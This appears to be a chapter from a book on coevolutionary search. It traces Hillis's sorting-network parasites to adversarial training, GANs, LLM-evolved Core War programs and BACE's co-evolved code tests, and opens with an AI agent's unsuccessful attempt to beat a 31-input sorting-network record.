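In October 2026, Ganesan (*Infinity Machine*, 2026) had an AI research agent try to beat the record for the smallest sorting network at some number of inputs between 25 and 40. The agent chose 31 inputs, where the record was 180 comparators. The record network is the best known 32-input network with one line removed, and no search had improved on it. The agent wrote a program that checks a network on all 2^31 binary inputs in about 8 to 15 seconds. Six fresh copies of the agent, one per run, then searched for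 a network with 179 comparators.

Several of the runs kept the first layers of the record network fixed and tested only the patterns those layers can output, the shortcut that Hillis could have used on 16 lines. With four fixed layers, 28,024 unsorted patterns remain. On the first 16 lines, the four layers match Hillis's opening, which produces 168 patterns. On the other 15, they act like the opening with an extra line that always holds a 1, which excludes only the pattern of all 0s and leaves 167. Together they produce 168 × 167 = 28,056 patterns, of which 32 are already sorted.

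In one run, the agent first tested each new network on 1,024 patterns that earlier candidates had failed, which raised the speed from about 52,000 to 300,000 networks per second on each processor core. Hillis had hoped for a similar speedup from his parasites. But the agent used these patterns only to reject bad networks quickly and did not rely on them to show that a network was correct.

None of the runs found a working network with 179 comparators. The closest attempt kept 60 comparators fixed, rearranged the other 119, and left one pattern unsorted. The agent had written its scoring rule backwards, so a 179-comparator network would have scored lower than the record, and none of the system's checks caught the mistake. The mistake did not affect the result, because every run returned a network with 180 comparators. The experiment took 2 hours and 38 minutes and cost $7.59 in model usage.

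## From coevolving test cases to adversarial training

### Who was first

Casas writes that Hillis was the first to propose coevolution in evolutionary computation. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, claims only that Hillis was the first to apply a coevolutionary algorithm successfully to problem-solving. This narrower claim is easier to defend because programs had improved against adapting opponents long before 1990.

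In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 to 10 hours of machine play. The program trained against a copy of itself, but it was not simulated evolution because it adjusted the weights of a single player and had no population to select from.

Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma strategies come closer, because in one experiment they evolved by playing one another. Axelrod (1987), in *Evolving New Strategies*, noted that a strategy's success then depended on which other strategies were common, and Hillis wanted the same effect from parasites.

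Whether Axelrod's experiment counts as coevolution depends on the definition. Cartlidge starts from the biologist Janzen's 1980 definition, in which a trait in one population changes in response to a second population, and the second then changes in response to the first. Hillis's hosts and parasites fit this definition, but Axelrod's experiment has only one population, and Cartlidge includes such systems only after relaxing the requirement for two.

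Hillis's main innovation was to separate solving from testing. Axelrod's strategies all played the same game and served as one another's tests, whereas Hillis's parasites never had to sort anything. This let later researchers replace the parasites with random tests, or make them milder, without changing the hosts. In 1994, Paredis applied the same separation to the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. According to Casas, one population held candidate arrangements and the other held the constraints they had to satisfy.

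Hillis could also measure success independently of the opponents, by counting the comparators in a correct network. A network with 61 comparators was better than one with 65, regardless of the parasites used to evolve it. Axelrod could not compare fixed and evolving opponents by the quality of the strategies they produced, because no strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is best against every opponent.

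### The min-max formula

Adversarial training means improving a system on inputs that an opponent chooses or generates to make it fail. In machine learning, the term usually refers to a way of making neural networks, such as image classifiers, harder to fool. The aim is to solve

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a training example such as a picture, and y is its correct label. The opponent chooses a change δ from a permitted set of small changes to make the error L as large as possible, and adds it to the picture. E is the average over all examples. Training adjusts the weights to keep this average worst-case error low.

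A program can rarely find the worst change exactly, so it usually takes a few steps along the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, to get a damaging picture. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that picture, and repeats this with other examples.

Hillis described his scoring in words, but it can take a similar form. Let F(n, t) be 0 if network n sorts input t, and 1 if it does not. A correct network is one for which the largest value of F over all 65,536 binary inputs is 0. That maximum is a poor guide for a search, because it is 1 for every faulty network, whether the network fails on one input or on thousands. Hillis gave partial credit by counting failures over the 10 to 20 tests in a parasite P:

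min_n max_P Σ_(t in P) F(n, t)

Selection favoured hosts that lowered this sum and parasites that raised it. As in adversarial training, neither side reached its optimum at each step. Each host met only the parasite at its own grid point, which might be weak.

| | Hillis's experiment | Adversarial training of a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | a population of sorting networks | the weights of a neural network |
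| What opposes it | a population of test sets | altered training examples |
| How both sides change | selection, crossover and mutation | usually steps along a gradient |
| Correct answer | the input in sorted order | the label of the unaltered example |
| Complete check | 65,536 tests | usually impossible |

Hillis could not use gradients because sorting networks are discrete. Tiny changes to a neural network's weights produce tiny changes in its error, but a comparator joins two particular lines, and there is nothing halfway between joining lines 3 and 7 and joining lines 3 and 8. Evolution can work with discrete programs because it uses only their scores.

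Parasites inherited tests that had worked against earlier hosts, so an attack could build up over many generations. Adversarial training usually doesn't retain earlier attacks, and instead computes a new change to each example from the model's current weights.

Cartlidge counts not having to define a fitness function as an advantage of coevolution. Hillis did not need that advantage, since the correct output for any test is the sorted input. A parasite could therefore hold any input. Adversarial training has to limit δ, the change made to a picture, because the original label is known to be correct only if the change is too small to turn, say, a cat into a dog.

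The reported benefits also differ. Adversarial training aims to reduce errors on difficult inputs, whereas Hillis's main result was a smaller network. The larger network that evolved without parasites already sorted every input.

### Generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which date from 2014, also set two learning systems against each other. One neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into samples such as pictures. Another, the discriminator, sees both real and generated pictures and gives each a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for pictures that look real. Al-Dujaili, Schmiedlechner and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Distributed Coevolutionary GANs*, write the objective as

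min_u max_v E_real [ φ(D_v(x)) ] + E_generated [ φ(1 − D_v(x)) ]

where u and v are the weights of the generator and the discriminator, D_v(x) is the discriminator's score for picture x, and φ is a function such as the logarithm. Training adjusts v to raise the total, which pushes the scores of real pictures towards 1 and those of generated ones towards 0. It adjusts u to lower the total, which makes the generated pictures harder to tell from real ones.

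If the generator corresponds to a host, the discriminator corresponds only loosely to a parasite. Hillis's parasites supplied problems, and a fixed rule determined whether the host had solved them. A discriminator judges the generator's output itself, using a learned standard of how closely that output resembles the data. The generator can score well by exploiting errors in that standard. A sorting network could not gain anything this way, because the fixed rule never counted an unsorted list as correct.

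Al-Dujaili and colleagues find a closer parallel in how the two methods fail. They match mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of picture, with a form of overspecialisation known in coevolution research as focusing. They also match vanishing gradients, in which the generator stops getting a useful signal for improvement, with the loss of selection pressure known as disengagement.

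They therefore tried remedies from coevolution. In a small test problem, a generator had to find the centres of two bell curves, a task on which ordinary gradient training can fail. They ran populations of ten for 100 generations, normally 120 times per experiment, and the coevolving generators consistently found the true centres. Their larger system, Lipizzaner, places generators and discriminators on a grid with edges that wrap around, like Hillis's hosts and parasites. Networks interact with those in neighbouring cells. Gradient steps change their weights, while random mutation changes settings such as the size of those steps.

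### Descent or resemblance

Lipizzaner's use of ideas from coevolution is documented, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues call Hillis's work seminal. But their paper appeared four years after the first GANs and contains no evidence that the inventors of GANs drew on Hillis.

In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity* (2020), Schmidhuber lists Samuel's checkers player and Hillis's parasites among the early adversarial settings in machine learning. But he calls GANs "quite different" from both, because the earlier work did not involve unsupervised neural networks, data modeling or gradient descent.

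Schmidhuber has a stake in the question because he argues that GANs are a special case of artificial curiosity, a method he published in 1990, the same year as Hillis's paper. In that method, one neural network chooses actions and another predicts their results, and the first is rewarded for the second's errors. Still, the three differences he lists are correct for Hillis's experiment. He also reports that the 2014 GAN paper compared GANs with predictability minimization, another of his methods, in which one network learns to produce codes that a second network cannot predict. This connects GANs to neural-network research of the early 1990s that did not involve sorting networks.

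The evidence therefore suggests that GANs resemble Hillis's method but do not descend from it. The two can share a min-max structure without one having inspired the other, since the idea is much older than both. Schmidhuber traces it to the game theory of 1944 and to chess programs from 1945 onwards, which choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will make the best reply.

### Programs that fight earlier winners

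Some recent research cites Hillis as a predecessor. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to evolve programs for Core War, a game from 1984. The programs, called warriors, share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. The memory holds both instructions and data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents' code or its own.

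The method starts with one warrior and evolves a second to defeat it. Each later round evolves a new warrior to do well in a battle with all the earlier winners. The language model writes new programs and modifies existing ones, in place of random mutation. To preserve variety within a round, the search keeps the best program found for each of many combinations of memory use and number of parallel processes. When Kumar and colleagues removed this feature, the search produced weaker warriors.

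They first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96.3 percent of these opponents, at least one of the evolved programs won or tied. But on average, each program beat or tied only 27.9 percent of the opponents. Like the strategies that Axelrod evolved against eight fixed opponents, the programs had become specialists.

Kumar and colleagues then ran the full method from 96 different starting warriors. Over successive rounds, the average warrior beat or tied a growing share of 317 human-written programs. One of the best beat or tied about 85 percent of them. When warriors trained against up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest, there were 77 percent fewer cycles, meaning trios in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

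Rosin and Belew had introduced a similar safeguard in the 1990s, the "hall of fame", which tests hosts against the best parasites of past generations as well as current ones. Casas recounts an objection from Nolfi and Floreano, who suspected that a growing archive would make evolution depend more and more on past opponents. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a related effect, in which each new winner makes up a smaller part of the opposition than the one before.

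Digital Red Queen is closer to Axelrod's experiment than to Hillis's in that both sides play the same game. Unlike either experiment, it keeps earlier winners fixed, so only the newest warrior adapts.

### When the tests may be wrong

*BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) keeps Hillis's division between solutions and tests. A language model writes programs from a description in ordinary English and also writes tests, and the system evolves the two together. Silva and Perera credit Hillis with showing that adversarial tests can push a search out of local optima, and Arcuri and Yao with applying the idea to programs and unit tests. Such earlier methods typically relied on a formal specification to check whether a program was correct.

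An English description provides no such check. A test consists of an input and an expected output, and the language model may get the expected output wrong. If the task is to sort a list and a test expects 3 1 2 to become 1 3 2, every correct program fails the test. Under Hillis's scoring, this test would score very high, because a parasite gained a point whenever its host failed. Evolution would then spread the faulty test and remove the correct programs.

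BACE therefore gives every program and every test a probability of being correct, starting at 20 percent for generated ones. Each result changes these probabilities by an amount that depends on how far the system trusts the other side. The one to three worked examples in the problem description serve as anchors, tests that the system treats as certainly correct. With Silva and Perera's settings, their formula multiplies the odds that a program is correct as follows, before a factor that can damp the changes:

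| Test | Probability that the test is correct | Program passes | Program fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New generated test | 20% | × 1.17 | × 0.95 |
| Trusted generated test | 90% | × 4.4 | × 0.11 |
| Example from the description | treated as 100% | × 5 | × 0 |

In BACE, failing a new test hardly counts against a program, while failing an example from the description rules it out. A test gains trust when trusted programs pass it, and loses trust when a program with less than about a 5 percent probability of being correct passes it. BACE also keeps tests that distinguish between programs and discards those that duplicate another test's results. A test that every program fails would have scored highest as one of Hillis's parasites, but BACE can't use it to determine which program is better.

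Silva and Perera tested BACE on 80 programming problems published after March 2025, averaging three runs. With the language model GPT-OSS-120b, BACE solved 72.5 percent, compared with 67.5 percent for CodeSIM, a rival that does not generate tests. AgentCoder, which treats its generated tests as correct, solved 52.1 percent, fewer than the 57.5 percent solved by asking the model directly for a program.

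They also measured what evolving the tests contributed, using the 37 hardest problems. Evolving programs against the worked examples and a fixed set of generated tests solved 44.1 percent of these problems, and evolving the tests as well solved 49.6 percent. The difference is about two problems, which is smaller than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 7.8 and 5.6 percentage points), so three runs are too few to show that evolving the tests helped. Evolving the programs made a clearer difference, since choosing the best program from an initial population with the same kinds of test solved only 33.3 percent.
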